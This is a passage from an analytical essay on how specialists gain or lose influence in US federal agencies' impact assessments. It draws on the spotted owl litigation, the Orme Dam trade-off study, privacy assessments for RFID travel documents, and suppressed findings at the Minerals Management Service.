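By then Thomas had replaced Dale Robertson as chief of the Forest Service. Robertson had risen through the line as a forester, district ranger and forest supervisor. Steen (1999), in *An Interview with F. Dale Robertson*, recounts that the Bush White House thought Robertson's use of the Thomas report restricted logging too much, and told the agriculture secretary to fire him. The secretary refused, but the Clinton administration removed Robertson in 1993 because it associated him with Republican priorities. Thomas's appointment was therefore only partly a victory for biologists over foresters, and Robertson had already adopted much of the policy Thomas took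 over.

### What the plan cost timber towns

The federal forests in the plan area produced about 4 billion board feet of timber a year in the 1980s. The planners expected 1.1 billion a year under the plan, but the agencies offered an average of only 526 million a year between 1995 and 2003. This implies a fall of nearly nine-tenths from the 1980s, though timber offered is not quite the same as timber cut. The industry called the plan a broken promise, although the planners had given 1.1 billion as an estimate.

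Mills that depended on federal logs lost most of their supply within a few years. County governments in western Oregon suffered too, because they received half the revenue from timber on the former railway lands and many had kept local taxes low as a result. Some later suspended police, library or mental health services at times.

Environmentalists replied that the industry had been shedding workers long before the lawsuits. They said machines had replaced loggers and mill hands, companies had moved to the American South as the old growth ran out, and exporters were sending Asia unprocessed logs that local mills could have sawn. Dwyer accepted much of this in 1991. He expected that reduced logging on federal land would divert some export logs to local mills, and he thought the economic harm would be temporary and that aid programmes could reduce it.

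Blumm and colleagues go further and write that log exports eliminated far more jobs than environmental protection did. Two of the three worked for environmental groups, and the paper gives no totals for checking the comparison. Automation and exports can explain a long decline in employment, but not why federal timber became so scarce so quickly. The injunctions and the plan probably mattered a great deal to a town whose only mill sawed federal logs, even if the mill would have employed fewer people each year anyway. Dwyer's view that the harm would be temporary also looks optimistic for the Oregon counties.

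Blumm and colleagues report that owl and murrelet numbers have continued to fall, although the stream rules have helped to stabilise populations of salmon and other fish.

### Which law gave the biologists authority

Accounts of the owl conflict often run the environmental laws together. The main court orders rested on three different ones:

| Order | Agency | Legal basis | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
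| Zilly, 1988 | Fish and Wildlife Service | Endangered Species Act | Agency had to reconsider listing the owl |
| Dwyer, May 1991 | Forest Service | National Forest Management Act | No new sales in owl habitat |
| Appeals court, 1992 | Bureau of Land Management | Endangered Species Act | No new sales until it consulted the Fish and Wildlife Service |
| Frye, June 1992 | Bureau of Land Management | NEPA | No sales in suitable owl habitat |
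| Dwyer, July 1992 | Forest Service | NEPA | Ban on new sales continued |

The difference matters because it determines what an agency must do to get an injunction lifted. Under NEPA alone, the Forest Service could have described the owl's likely extinction in full and resumed logging, just as it could lawfully have accepted the loss of every deer at Sandy Butte. The viability rule removed that option, because a plan that let the owl die out would be unlawful however thorough the analysis. The Endangered Species Act likewise barred agencies from jeopardising a listed species.

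NEPA still had a substantial effect. Impact statements and the comments on them put the weaknesses of the Service's plans on the public record years before the main rulings. NEPA injunctions kept sales on hold in 1992 and 1993, when the Service had already accepted the Thomas committee's strategy and might otherwise have resumed logging under it. NEPA was especially important for the Bureau of Land Management because the viability rule did not cover it. Dwyer's third criticism of the 1992 EIS pushed the government to consider the whole forest as well as the owl. Hungerford gives the NEPA injunctions much of the credit for Clinton's broader approach.

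That credit is deserved for the plan's timing and breadth, but less so for the fall in logging. The two departments said they had chosen the highest sustainable timber level among the options likely to satisfy existing laws and policies, and substantive standards set that limit. If NEPA had been the only law involved, the agencies would probably have produced a much better EIS after 1992 and then sold far more timber, though years of delay might have persuaded them to compromise.

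The owl case therefore strongly supports one part of Taylor's argument. The same biologists, with much the same message, had far more authority after the injunctions than before. The litigants also needed the biologists, since their best evidence came from people like Shaffer and O'Halloran. The case is much weaker evidence that an assessment duty can produce such authority by itself. It is also extreme, because few specialists ever have the backing of a court order covering three states.

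Looking back in 1999, Robertson divided the credit similarly. He thought NEPA had ended forestry's position as the leading profession in the Service by requiring interdisciplinary work, but he called the Endangered Species Act the "hammer" that drove the change.

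## Analytic methods as a source of authority: the Orme Dam decision

Forest Service biologists gained authority when judges stopped the agency's timber sales. At the Bureau of Reclamation, a group of new employees gained influence over a proposed dam in Arizona by designing the method the Bureau used to compare its options. They had no injunction to support them and were not senior enough to approve or reject anything. The sociologist Wendy Espeland worked for a year as a social analyst on their study and did fieldwork on the reservation that the dam would have flooded. She wrote about the decision in an article, *Legally Mediated Identity* (1994), and a book, *The Struggle for Water* (1998).

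### A dam site above a reservation

The Bureau wanted to build Orme Dam near Phoenix, where the Salt and Verde rivers meet. It was part of the Central Arizona Project, a system of canals and pumps that carries Colorado River water to Phoenix and Tucson. The dam would have stored some of that water and protected Phoenix from floods. *Waters Resist* (Cooper, 2020) describes a dam a mile long and 190 feet high. Its reservoir would have covered nearly two-thirds of the Fort McDowell reservation, where about 400 Yavapai lived, and submerged their cemetery and 120 prehistoric sites.

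The government had moved the Yavapai before, in February 1875, when it marched about 1,400 people, most of them Yavapai, some 200 miles over mountains in winter to an Apache reservation. Many died on the way. In 1903 Theodore Roosevelt gave them the Fort McDowell reservation, a small part of their old territory, and promised that nobody would force them off it.

The Bureau of Reclamation promoted Orme Dam from the 1940s. Espeland searched the reports from the first thirty years and found no mention of the Yavapai. Congress authorised the Central Arizona Project in 1968. According to the Bureau's history of the project, the law called for Orme Dam "or suitable alternative", so the government could later choose a substitute without a new law.

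### The statements of 1972 and 1976

NEPA made little difference at first. In the Central Arizona Project's *CAP Oral History* (2004), Bill Plummer, who reviewed impact statements for the Interior Department, recalls that the Bureau's first one covered a massive dam in California in about 21 pages. He had to tell the Bureau's defensive commissioner that it was inadequate. The Bureau's 1972 statement on the whole Central Arizona Project still left out the Yavapai. A manager later asked Espeland how the Bureau was supposed to know that this law would matter. She thinks managers took it seriously only after environmental groups had used impact statements against them and courts had forced agencies to hire new kinds of people to write the statements.

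In 1976 the Bureau published a draft statement on Orme Dam alone, its first to analyse what the dam would do to the Yavapai. The outside consultants who wrote that analysis reasoned that because Yavapai culture had survived earlier removals, it must contain "vigorous survival elements" and would probably survive this one too. The Yavapai and their supporters began to organise against the dam, and the Bureau later withdrew the statement.

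### Engineers and newcomers

In 1978 the Bureau started again with the Central Arizona Water Control Study, the largest and most expensive study it had ever done. Planners, sociologists, biologists and decision experts it had hired because of NEPA led the study. Many of the Bureau's engineers were hostile to the law.

Espeland calls the newcomers the New Guard and the dam's long-standing champions the Old Guard. Dobbin's (1999) review of her book, *The Struggle for Water*, explains that the Old Guard expected the dam to succeed on its technical merits. The New Guard had learned to treat controversy as a political problem that officials solve by building consensus.

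The newcomers could not win an argument with the engineers about concrete or river flows. But NEPA required the Bureau to compare plans that differed in cost, flood protection, and effects on wildlife and people, and the engineers had no good way to do this. The engineers had often left out information that was hard to measure or that counted against a dam. The New Guard proposed a formal method, based on economic and psychological theories of rational choice, for comparing the plans on all these factors together.

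This gave them work that nobody else in the Bureau could do. It also seemed likely to produce a record showing judges, opponents and other agencies that the Bureau had considered its options fairly and counted the public's preferences. Espeland cites the historian Theodore Porter, who argues that officials value quantitative rigour most when others suspect them of bias. The Bureau badly needed such protection after the 1976 statement.

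Engineers still supplied designs and cost estimates, but these now went into a comparison that others had set up. Whoever runs the comparison can influence which plans enter it, which effects count and whose opinions decide how much each effect matters. In *Analyzing Tradeoffs* (2024), the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers tells planners that success usually depends more on organising and running the process than on the technical method. If so, the New Guard's position as managers of the study may have mattered as much as their theory.

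### How weights rank plans

The basic method has four steps. Staff draw up alternatives, including one in which the agency does nothing, and predict the effects of each. They convert every effect to a common scale. They then give each effect a weight that reflects how much people care about it, and add up the results. If *s* is a plan's score on an effect and *w* is the weight of that effect, the plan's total is

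V = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

The Orme study was more complicated and did not combine all effects into one total. Its economists expressed effects as prices. Its survey of public values turned people's preferences into numbers by asking about trade-offs. Its social analysts rated and weighted effects on communities in a "Social Well Being Account".

A small example with invented numbers shows how the arithmetic works. Each cell gives a predicted effect and then its score, where 100 is the best result among the three plans and 0 is the worst.

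| Effect | Large dam | Several smaller works | No action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood damage avoided each year | $40m (100) | $30m (75) | $0 (0) |
| Construction cost | $400m (20) | $500m (0) | $0 (100) |
| River habitat lost | 20 miles (0) | 8 miles (60) | 0 miles (100) |
| People forced to move | 400 (0) | 0 (100) | 0 (100) |

Suppose the public puts 60 per cent of the weight on flood protection, 20 per cent on cost, and 10 per cent each on habitat and forced moves. The large dam scores highest with 64 points, against 61 for the smaller works and 40 for doing nothing. If people shift 10 percentage points of weight from flood protection to forced moves, the smaller works score highest with 63.5, against 54 for the dam and 50 for doing nothing. A shift of 2.4 percentage points would produce a tie between the dam and the smaller works. The analysts who word the questions and ask the public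 about its preferences can therefore strongly influence a close result.

The weights also determine how much flood protection offsets forced relocation. Under the second set, forcing 400 people to move lowers a plan's score by 20 points, and avoiding another $16 million of flood damage a year raises it by the same amount. Under the first set, avoiding about $6.7 million a year would be enough to offset the relocation. Giving more weight to the people who would have to move increases the amount needed, but a large enough reduction in flood damage can always offset their relocation.

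An ordinary weight can't express the view that no amount of flood protection could justify the move. Putting all the weight on forced moves doesn't work either, because the score would then leave out floods and still count moving 200 people as half as bad as moving 400. The Bureau could have ruled out any plan that displaced the community and scored only the rest, but someone with authority would have had to impose that veto before the calculation started.

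### What the Yavapai objected to

Sociologists use the term commensuration for putting different values on a common scale. Espeland found that most Yavapai thought this was the wrong way to think about their land. To them, being Yavapai meant having a relationship with that particular land, where their ancestors had lived and died. One teenager compared the land to a mother, whom nobody would sell.

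To explain this, Espeland borrows the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that part of having some relationships is refusing to trade them. A person who would name a price for a friend has misunderstood friendship, however high the price. By the same reasoning, putting even a very high price on Yavapai land would misrepresent what the land meant to them. Dobbin notes that when the Yavapai said the land was not for sale, New Guard officials assumed they were bargaining for more money.

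The framework also largely left out the past, because it compared the plans by their future effects. The march of 1875 had happened whichever plan the government chose, so it could not affect the ranking. Current advice at the Bureau has the same effect. Elmer (2021), in *Trade-Off Analysis Methodology to Evaluate Alternatives for Water Resource Management*, warns that a criterion on which all plans score equally does little to help people choose, although analysts may keep it to show that they considered it.

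Leaving out history hurt the Yavapai more than anyone else, because it made moving them look more like moving a white suburb. It also hid the fact that for nearly eighty years government officials had refused to help the Yavapai develop the reservation because they expected to relocate the tribe. Supporters of the dam then complained that the land was going to waste.

Espeland somewhat overstates how much the method was to blame. The past is the same under every plan, but Orme would have broken Roosevelt's promise and some other plans would not have, a difference analysts could have scored. The study's social analysts did use the history of forced removals to justify giving the land a large weight, but they described that history only briefly, in a report that few people saw. The impact statement and the most widely circulated briefing papers left it out, which was a choice about what to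 publish. The deeper problem remains, however, because enough flood protection can outweigh a broken promise once the promise is scored like any other effect.

The method gave the new staff a recognised role in an agency run by engineers, and gave the Yavapai a formal place in the decision after decades of being ignored. Espeland calls this a big improvement over silence. But the officials most willing to take the Yavapai's interests into account also described those interests in a way that many Yavapai found false. One elder told Espeland, "White men like to count things that aren't there." The Yavapai could not change the terms on which the Bureau included them.

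Most residents still cooperated with the study, because they thought a boycott was too risky. They let strangers attend community events and sat through long interviews. But they also took their case to reporters and politicians, rather than relying on the analysts to speak for them.

### Why the government chose another plan

In September 1981, nearly a hundred Yavapai, about a quarter of the reservation's population, walked 32 miles to the state capitol in temperatures of up to 110 degrees Fahrenheit. They presented the walk as a re-enactment of the 1875 march and gave the governor a message handwritten on bark, which they hoped bureaucrats would find hard to file away. Television and newspapers covered them sympathetically. On 6 November, Interior Secretary James Watt announced that the government preferred Plan 6, which left out Orme Dam but included a new dam on the Agua Fria River,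 Cliff Dam on the Verde and a higher Roosevelt Dam on the Salt.

In another review of *The Struggle for Water*, McCool credits both a small tribe and "an alienated group of number-crunching bureaucrats" with stopping Orme. Espeland was less interested in explaining the outcome than in how the conflict changed the people involved. But she argues in a footnote that nobody would have devised the compromise if NEPA had not forced the Bureau to prepare alternatives, and that without an acceptable alternative the government would surely have built Orme.

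This is a strong argument for the importance of the law but a weaker one for that of the New Guard, because parts of the compromise were older than their study. The contents page of the withdrawn *Draft Environmental Statement* (1976) already lists an option combining a dam on the Agua Fria with flood storage at Roosevelt. In their study, the New Guard developed such ideas into a plan that Arizona's leaders could support, which the 1976 statement had failed to do.

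Politicians, as well as the analysts, helped reopen the decision. In April 1977 President Carter recommended dropping Orme because it cost too much and less harmful alternatives existed. Congress agreed to withhold the money but refused to cancel its authorisation of the dam, so Orme was still a possibility when the study began. According to the Bureau of Reclamation's history, the study came from a request by Carter's interior secretary.

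The importance of the march is also hard to judge because it came so late. In *Watt stopped in Fountain Hills before Orme decision*, Cruikshank recalls that his local newspaper expected Watt to announce the decision on 15 September, before the march began. The march may have helped to settle the matter, but Yavapai opposition had been building for years, and the community had refused to negotiate over an offer of $33 million.

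According to a press release in the Colorado Water Conservation Board's *News Articles/Press Releases* file, the government gave three reasons for preferring Plan 6: it had strong local support, met the requirements of the 1968 law, and did not harm Indian lands. The last reason is closer to the veto the Yavapai wanted than to a weighted score. A press release includes only the reasons officials were willing to give, but this one suggests that the Yavapai's refusal to trade had reached the decision-makers.

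Local support depended on having a substitute for Orme. Floods in 1980 had increased the demand for protection, and the governor's advisory committee agreed to Plan 6, in which a higher Roosevelt Dam would supply the extra water storage that people had wanted from Orme. If the only choice had been Orme or nothing, the Yavapai would have had to overcome the opposition of a large city that had just flooded. If they had accepted the money, the analysts would have had one less reason to look for a substitute. Most plausibly, the protest and Carter's intervention made Orme politically costly, and the study gave Orme's supporters an alternative they could accept. How the public's weights ranked the plans probably mattered less than having an acceptable plan among them.

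Lawsuits played a smaller direct part than Taylor's argument suggests. Citizens Concerned About the Project sued in 1975, arguing that building certain canal works would commit the government to Orme, and lost in 1977. No court ordered a change to the dam, but the possibility of a lawsuit still influenced the New Guard, who designed their method partly to satisfy judges.

Litigation had a clearer effect on Plan 6. In 1985 environmental groups sued to stop Cliff Dam, which they said would endanger nesting bald eagles. They also argued that the Bureau had published its final impact statement without first circulating a draft that properly described the alternatives. Two years later the groups and Arizona's members of Congress agreed to drop Cliff Dam. The New Guard had hoped for a decision that everyone would finally accept, but outsiders removed one of the plan's main parts.

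### The method after Orme

The Yavapai's criticism did not discredit the method inside the Bureau. Espeland reported that by 1994 such techniques were more widespread than ever, both in the Bureau and elsewhere. The Bureau now requires a trade-off analysis in its regional studies of future water shortages. The U.S. Geological Survey's *Decision analysis* report (2015) describes a similar method for comparing ways of releasing water from Glen Canyon Dam on the Colorado River.

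The method's survival may reflect agency learning, although the current requirement comes from a programme created in 2010 and may have little to do with Orme. The learning has also been uneven. Elmer found that the Bureau's trade-off analyses used widely varying methods, and that its staff had struggled to consider measured and unmeasured effects together. The guide's solution is to put both kinds of effect on an equivalent scale.

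## Where specialists sit: reporting lines and independence

The New Guard ran the Orme study themselves, which is unusual. Most specialists assess a project that belongs to somebody else. How much they can change it depends partly on who hired them, who reads their work and how early they join, and NEPA leaves most of this to the agency. The usual arrangements differ roughly as follows:

| Where the specialist works | Who controls the job | Who reads the work first | When the specialist joins |
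|---|---|---|---|
| Project office | The manager responsible for the project | The same manager | While the options are still open |
| Separate unit in the agency | The head of that unit | The project office, then senior officials | When the project office asks, sometimes after it has settled on a plan |
| Headquarters or regional office | Senior officials | The local office, then whoever approves the project | Often when a draft is ready for review |
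| Outside contractor | The office that pays for the contract | The staff who manage the contract | When the contract starts |

### Arrangements in four agencies

For *Exploring National Environmental Policy Act Processes Across Federal Land Management Agencies*, Stern and Mortimer (2009) interviewed 25 people in 2006 and 2007: nine from the Bureau of Land Management, eight from the Forest Service, six from the National Park Service and two from the Army Corps. The sample is too small to represent any of these agencies, and practice varied as much within them as between them.

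A Forest Service interviewee estimated that about 90 per cent of the time an interdisciplinary team consisted of whoever held the relevant jobs in the district. A ranger could therefore seldom pick a more compliant biologist for a difficult timber sale, but the biologist had to go on working with the same ranger afterwards. Corps project managers asked division heads for anyone who was free. In the parks, the superintendent or a deputy usually chose the team leader, mainly for knowledge of the subject. The Bureau of Land Management gave more weight to experience with NEPA, project management and getting on with people. These qualities suit someone who has to finish an assessment, and most interviewees had finishing in mind. Eighteen of the 25 counted a project going ahead as a sign that the process had succeeded, while four mentioned a good decision.

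Headquarters staff sometimes wrote the entire EIS. The Park Service's Denver office could do this when a court had ordered an EIS or the project was especially complex, though it tended to cost more. More often, higher offices reviewed what a local team had written. Staff at the Bureau of Land Management complained that state offices sent in reviewers at "maybe the 10th hour" who had never worked on the project. The complaint comes from the people under review, and a late reviewer may be the only one with no stake in the design. But even a good objection that late means redoing months of work.

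Moving a specialist to headquarters also changes the pressures on them. *After the vote* (Struthers, Arnold and colleagues, 2021), a review of research on how agencies use climate evidence, reports that centralised agencies tend to respond to national politics and field offices to local demands. A biologist in Washington may avoid pressure to meet the ranger's timber target but face pressure to follow the president's priorities. Distance may also change what specialists care about. In the Forest Service survey by Stern and colleagues, advisory staff put more weight on disclosing the analysis well than team members or line officers did.

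Contractors gathered data, ran public meetings or wrote whole statements. Interviewees liked them best for small, well-defined tasks. Some complained about the cost or the contractors' weak grasp of the subject, and one recalled contractors who "were in part getting paid on volume". Contractors also leave, which matters more to Taylor's argument because they can't speak up at the start of the next project. They may also want another contract from the same office. In 1976, consultants working for the agency that wanted to build Orme Dam concluded that Yavapai culture would probably survive it.

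In one arrangement that doesn't fit the table, the Corps paid to place Fish and Wildlife Service employees in its own offices. They could join a project early, but they still belonged to an agency with its own legal powers over endangered species. Interviewees at the Corps and the Bureau of Land Management said that having such people on a team made the process smoother. A smoother process doesn't show that they protected wildlife, because a biologist who never objected would also smooth it.

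### Independence against early entry

For *Structure and Process* (2017), Stuart Shapiro, a public policy scholar who used to work in the White House office that reviews regulations, interviewed 16 people who worked on cost-benefit analysis and 16 who worked on environmental assessment. Together they had conducted or reviewed more than a thousand analyses. Analysts with more independence could more easily challenge what their agency wanted to do. But they also joined the process later, and their independence may have limited their long-term effect on the agency's culture. In terms of Taylor's chain, independence helps a specialist bargain but may make it harder for the agency to learn.

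The analysts clearly preferred independence. They may be right to prefer it, but independence also makes a job more pleasant, and people inside a project office may have had influence that neither they nor anyone else noticed.

In *Economists in the Bureaucracy*, Shapiro and Stanley (2016) explain more clearly how the pressure works. Agencies must estimate the costs and benefits of major regulations, and some put the economists who do this in the office that writes the rule. One of the 15 economists they interviewed said that as long as programme staff write the economists' performance appraisals, "they will get the results they want", without having to ask for them. But the economists also said they had the most influence when they joined early, and those in programme offices were more likely to be present when the agency considered its options. Taylor had already warned in 1984 that analysts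 could be so integrated that the agency co-opts them, or so autonomous that they become irrelevant.

Shapiro and Stanley also used scores out of 60 that researchers at the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre, had given to 108 regulatory analyses from 2008 to 2012. The average score was 26.55 for agencies that relied only on economists in programme offices, 30.44 for those that also had economists in an independent office, and 30.52 for those that relied mainly on an independent office. The differences were not statistically significant.

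A larger statistical study, described on the political science site Good Authority, controlled for workload, deadlines and the number of economists. It too found better analysis where agencies grouped their economists together, but it found no statistical support for the fear that separation reduces their influence. This counts against half of Shapiro's trade-off. However, influence is hard to measure from outside, because the published rule doesn't show when an economist informally talked a colleague out of a bad idea.

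### One privacy duty, two departments

The E-Government Act of 2002 created a duty roughly modelled on NEPA's. Before a federal agency develops or buys a computer system that holds personal information, it must assess the effect on privacy and, where practicable, publish the result. Under White House guidance, the assessment must also identify the risks, discuss alternatives and explain the final design. In *Privacy Decisionmaking in Administrative Agencies*, Bamberger and Mulligan (2008) compared how the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security carried out this duty when both wanted to put radio chips in travel documents. A device can read such a chip without touching it, so a stranger might secretly collect the data, which is called skimming.

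The State Department planned to put a radio chip in each passport, holding the owner's photograph and the details on the data page. Its staff were discussing skimming, the secret reading of a chip from a distance, in January 2003. Yet the published privacy assessment, completed in 2004, had only seven paragraphs and mentioned neither the radio technology nor any risk from it. The department ordered tests of the chip's vulnerability in February 2005, the same month it published the proposed rule. In that rule, it rejected encryption because the chip held only what was already printed in the passport, although a chip, unlike a printed page, can be read through a closed cover. After criticism, the department added shielding to the cover, a code that locked the data, and encryption. The passports came out a year late, and the department never considered whether radio chips were the right technology.

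The Department of Homeland Security wanted to put chips in the forms that foreign visitors carried, to record when they left the country by land. The guidance let agencies decide whether to assess systems that held data on foreigners, so the department did more than was required when it assessed its visitor-tracking programme, US-VISIT. It published two assessments in 2004, of 8 and 33 pages, which described the system's design, the threats to privacy and the measures against each threat. The department's privacy officer discussed them with privacy and immigration groups, and some of the groups' concerns led to changes in later assessments and in the design. The chip would hold only a number that pointed to a record in a database.

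Homeland Security abandoned the chips in visitors' forms in 2007 because they could show that a form had left the country but not that the right visitor had left with it. Bamberger and Mulligan believe the assessments, and the outside attention they brought, did a lot to expose such weaknesses.

### The privacy officer's position

Bamberger and Mulligan give three reasons for the difference, starting with the privacy officer's standing. The law that set up Homeland Security also created the first privacy officer post required by federal statute. Nuala O'Connor Kelly, who filled it, was well known among privacy professionals and reported directly to the secretary, Tom Ridge. The statute required the privacy officer to report to Congress each year, and Kelly interpreted this as a right to speak to Congress, the press and the public without clearance, even about the department's failures. She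 stopped the department and the White House from editing her office's privacy assessments, though the annual report went through a review.

This gave Kelly leverage even though nobody had challenged a privacy assessment in court by 2008, because a manager who ignored Kelly risked having to explain it to Congress or a newspaper. At the State Department, the official responsible for privacy was the assistant secretary for administration, who had many other duties. Some of the civil servants who did the daily privacy work had impressive experience, but none had Kelly's rank. Officials in that kind of post sent their privacy reports to their own department's inspector general, so they had no independent route to Congress.

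Kelly also hired lawyers, technologists and people who knew how government worked, several of whom had dealt with privacy in earlier jobs. She placed privacy officers in the operating divisions as well as in her central office, and US-VISIT had its own. As a result, specialists could hear of plans early, and Kelly could take their objections to the department's leadership.

The third reason is an outside committee of privacy and security experts, which Kelly persuaded Ridge to set up. It met every quarter, chose its own agenda and questioned officials about their projects. Bamberger and Mulligan probably give it too much credit for the two assessments, since the department published both before announcing the committee's first members in February 2005. The committee may have had more effect on what happened to the chips later, but its influence there was also limited. In the Cato Institute's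 *Should Government Identity Documents Use RFID*, a member recounts that the committee published a draft report sceptical of using radio chips to identify people, which upset both the department's bureaus and the companies selling the chips. A few months later, the committee declined to adopt the final version.

### What two cases can show

The comparison shows that one law can produce both a perfunctory assessment and a serious one, but the departments differed in too many ways to tell which difference mattered most. Homeland Security was new and had few settled habits, and its secretary happened to support Kelly. It was also under pressure over US-VISIT. In December 2003 Senator Joseph Lieberman, who had written the E-Government Act, publicly complained that the department had not assessed the programme properly. The first assessment was out by early February. Much of what Bamberger and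 Mulligan report about Kelly's office also comes from an interview with Kelly, who had good reason to think her independence was important.

The State Department's passports also ended up with serious protections, but outsiders got them added after the design was finished. Homeland Security dealt with much of the risk while it was still planning. On this evidence, a strong internal specialist may affect when an agency deals with a problem more than whether it does.

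Homeland Security did not do well everywhere either. According to figures for 2006, after Kelly had left, it lacked a proper assessment for 76 per cent of the systems that needed one, compared with 16 per cent across the government. These figures are not much use for ranking agencies, since the State Department reported having 151 per cent of the assessments it needed. *APA Comments*, by the privacy campaign group EPIC, describes numerous failures over a decade to carry out required assessments, at Homeland Security and elsewhere.

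Kelly's authority depended heavily on who was secretary and who ran the privacy office. The next secretary, Michael Chertoff, created a central policy office that drew power away from the privacy office. Kelly's post was vacant for ten months, and her successor pressed the office's authority less and had weaker ties to the privacy profession. But some of the practice survived. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group that had waited more than a year for the State Department to answer its complaint, told the Senate that Homeland Security's assessments were still 25 to 35 pages long, while most of the State Department's were one or two pages (CDT 2008). Length is a poor measure of quality, as NEPA's padded statements show, but a one-page assessment of a national passport system can't contain much analysis.

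### Combining the two

Bamberger and Mulligan favour a privacy officer who reports both to the head of the agency and to Congress, with a central office, specialists in each division and outside expert reviewers. They point to a 2007 bill that would have given Homeland Security's privacy officer access to all of the department's documents and made the department report to Congress if it removed or transferred the officer. They admit that these aims conflict. An officer who reports to the head of the agency gains rank but depends on one person's support. Specialists in the divisions hear about plans sooner but are harder to keep independent. Colleagues may also cooperate less with somebody whose job is to monitor them.

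The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on procedure, reached a similar position on economists. Its *Agency Economists* (2019) endorses no single structure, but suggests ways to offset the weaknesses of each. An agency with a separate economics unit should put its economists on the teams that write rules from the outset. An agency that keeps them in programme offices should make sure their supervisors don't discourage objective analysis and have a central office check the work. In both cases, the chief economist should have a way to raise concerns with the head of the agency.

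Using both kinds of office doesn't fully solve the problem, because an economist in a programme office may still damage their career by telling the central office that the analysis is bad. It would help if someone outside the project appraised the economist and decided on promotions. Among Stern and Mortimer's examples, the Fish and Wildlife Service employees in Corps offices come closest to this. But the Corps paid for their posts, and they still depended on project staff to invite them to early meetings.

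## How specialists are sidelined, absorbed or punished

Managers who don't want to hear an objection can sideline specialists by consulting them late, or by editing or overruling what they write. Specialists may also be absorbed over time, coming to see their job as producing documents that survive review. If they keep objecting, managers can punish them by reassigning them. Each of these breaks Taylor's chain inside the agency, even when outsiders are ready to sue.

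### A finding that would have delayed an oil lease

In 2006 the Alaska office of the Minerals Management Service was preparing to auction oil leases in the Beaufort Sea. It was writing an environmental assessment, which would end the review if it found no significant effect. Jeff Childs, a biologist in the office, studied how the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill had affected fish in Prince William Sound. He concluded that local fish populations in the Beaufort would probably need three or more generations to recover from a large spill. That finding would have forced the agency to write a full environmental impact statement (EIS).

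According to *U.S. agency overseeing oil drilling ignored warnings of risks* (Eilperin, 2010), the head of the assessment section kept the analysis out of the draft for headquarters because it "will trigger an EIS" and delay the lease by at least a year. Six days later, a regional supervisor told Childs in a handwritten note that a delay would "not go over well with HQ and others". Childs balked at deleting the finding, so another manager rewrote it. The agency held the sale in April 2007 and received $42 million in bids. Native American groups challenged the sale in court and lost.

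Karkkainen described agencies that reduce a project's harm until it no longer needs a full impact statement. In this case, the managers understated the harm in the documents without changing the project.

For *Offshore Oil And Gas Development* (2010), GAO, Congress's auditor, interviewed all 19 people in the office's two environmental sections. It also examined a warning about invasive species that another expert drafted for a 2006 assessment, with suggestions for limiting the damage. Managers deleted the analysis, and the final version listed the topic under "Resources Not Considered Further". The expert objected, and said the managers produced no documents to support the change. GAO allowed that the managers may have had valid reasons, but the office had no written process for reviewing scientists' findings, which left it open to accusations of misconduct.

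In an April 2008 memorandum, headquarters had told managers to discuss such changes with the relevant expert and keep a record. The Alaska managers did not show their staff the memorandum until the auditors asked about it. They also shared information only with people they thought needed it, so one analyst assessing a planned lease sale was unsure where a pipeline would cross the Alaska Peninsula. The managers replied that they had to protect companies' confidential data, keep everyone working from the same assumptions and meet deadlines. The Interior Department generally agreed with GAO's findings and promised new guidance by the end of 2010.

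Losing a lawsuit made managers in the Alaska office less willing to listen to specialists, according to current and former employees interviewed for *Arctic Drilling Proposal Advanced Amid Concern* (Yardley, 2010). Taylor's account predicts the opposite. In 2008 an appeals court rejected the office's assessment of Shell's plan to explore for oil, because it discussed gaps in the data at length and then abruptly concluded that any effects would be insignificant. The court later withdrew its opinion without explanation. Shell dropped the plan and submitted a new one, and the project fell at least three years behind. The employees said the office restricted who could see information about threats and limited the documents a court might later read. In May 2010 the same court upheld the review of Shell's new plan.

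In the earlier inequality, a written objection gave a specialist leverage by raising the chance that the agency would lose in court. A manager can remove that leverage by keeping the objection out of the record, which is easier than changing the project or answering the objection. However, the employees spoke anonymously, and the second review may have been better than the first.

GAO's findings are about Alaska, while the blowout happened in the Gulf of Mexico, where a manager told the auditors that analysts could see all the relevant data. But Eilperin found a similar edit in the Gulf. A May 2000 draft analysis of deepwater drilling there warned that the industry had limited experience of controlling deepwater wells. The final version, finished the same month, omitted the warning and concluded that a full statement was unnecessary because most deepwater work was much like conventional drilling.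 Nobody can know whether a full statement would have prevented the blowout. In 2010 the Interior Department's deputy secretary, David Hayes, conceded that the agency had made decisions without scientific justification, and said its scientific culture was changing.

A reorganisation can sideline many specialists at once. According to Nextgov's *EPA's research efforts are swayed by administration priorities, official says* (2026), the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) closed its independent research office in July 2025 and put a replacement inside the administrator's office. The agency's top science official later confirmed to Congress that political appointees influence the new office's work.

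### Why specialists stop arguing

Absorption is harder to document than sidelining because nobody has to delete anything. It probably happens gradually. A biologist joins an agency hoping to change projects, but finds that the managers who write the biologist's appraisals mostly want assessments finished on time. The specialists who mind this most leave, and the others start to judge an assessment by whether it would hold up in court or under review.

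The Alaska office fits this description fairly well. One former scientist told Yardley that managers "labeled and ostracized" people who objected, but gave promotions and cash awards to those who went along. Eilperin reports that the agency's officials also received bonuses for meeting leasing deadlines. Between 2003 and 2008, 11 to 50 per cent of the assessment section's analysts left each year. By May 2009, only two of the eleven analysts GAO interviewed there had worked in the office for more than three and a half years. GAO did not say why people left, though many told Yardley that managers had pressed them to rewrite their work or had rewritten it for them. The office had no handbook, and managers relied on experienced staff to teach newcomers, but few of those staff remained.

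Evidence from other agencies is less direct. Absorption could explain why Forest Service team members worried about lawsuits in the 2008 survey, and why most of the people Stern and Mortimer interviewed counted a project going ahead as a success. But neither study followed anyone over time, so these people may have held the same views when they were hired. The Forest Service team members also chose reduced environmental harm more often than a completed project as a measure of success, so they had not abandoned the purpose of the work.

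Budgets can have the same effect on a whole agency. The Army inspector general's investigation of the Upper Mississippi locks study found that the Corps had become an advocate for large navigation projects. *Pentagon Report Vindicates Corps Whistleblower*, a press release from Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility, which represents government environmental staff, lists three causes identified by the investigation: the Corps planned to enlarge its own programme, depended on money tied to projects, and treated barge companies as customers. In such a system, a study that advises against building may leave colleagues without work.

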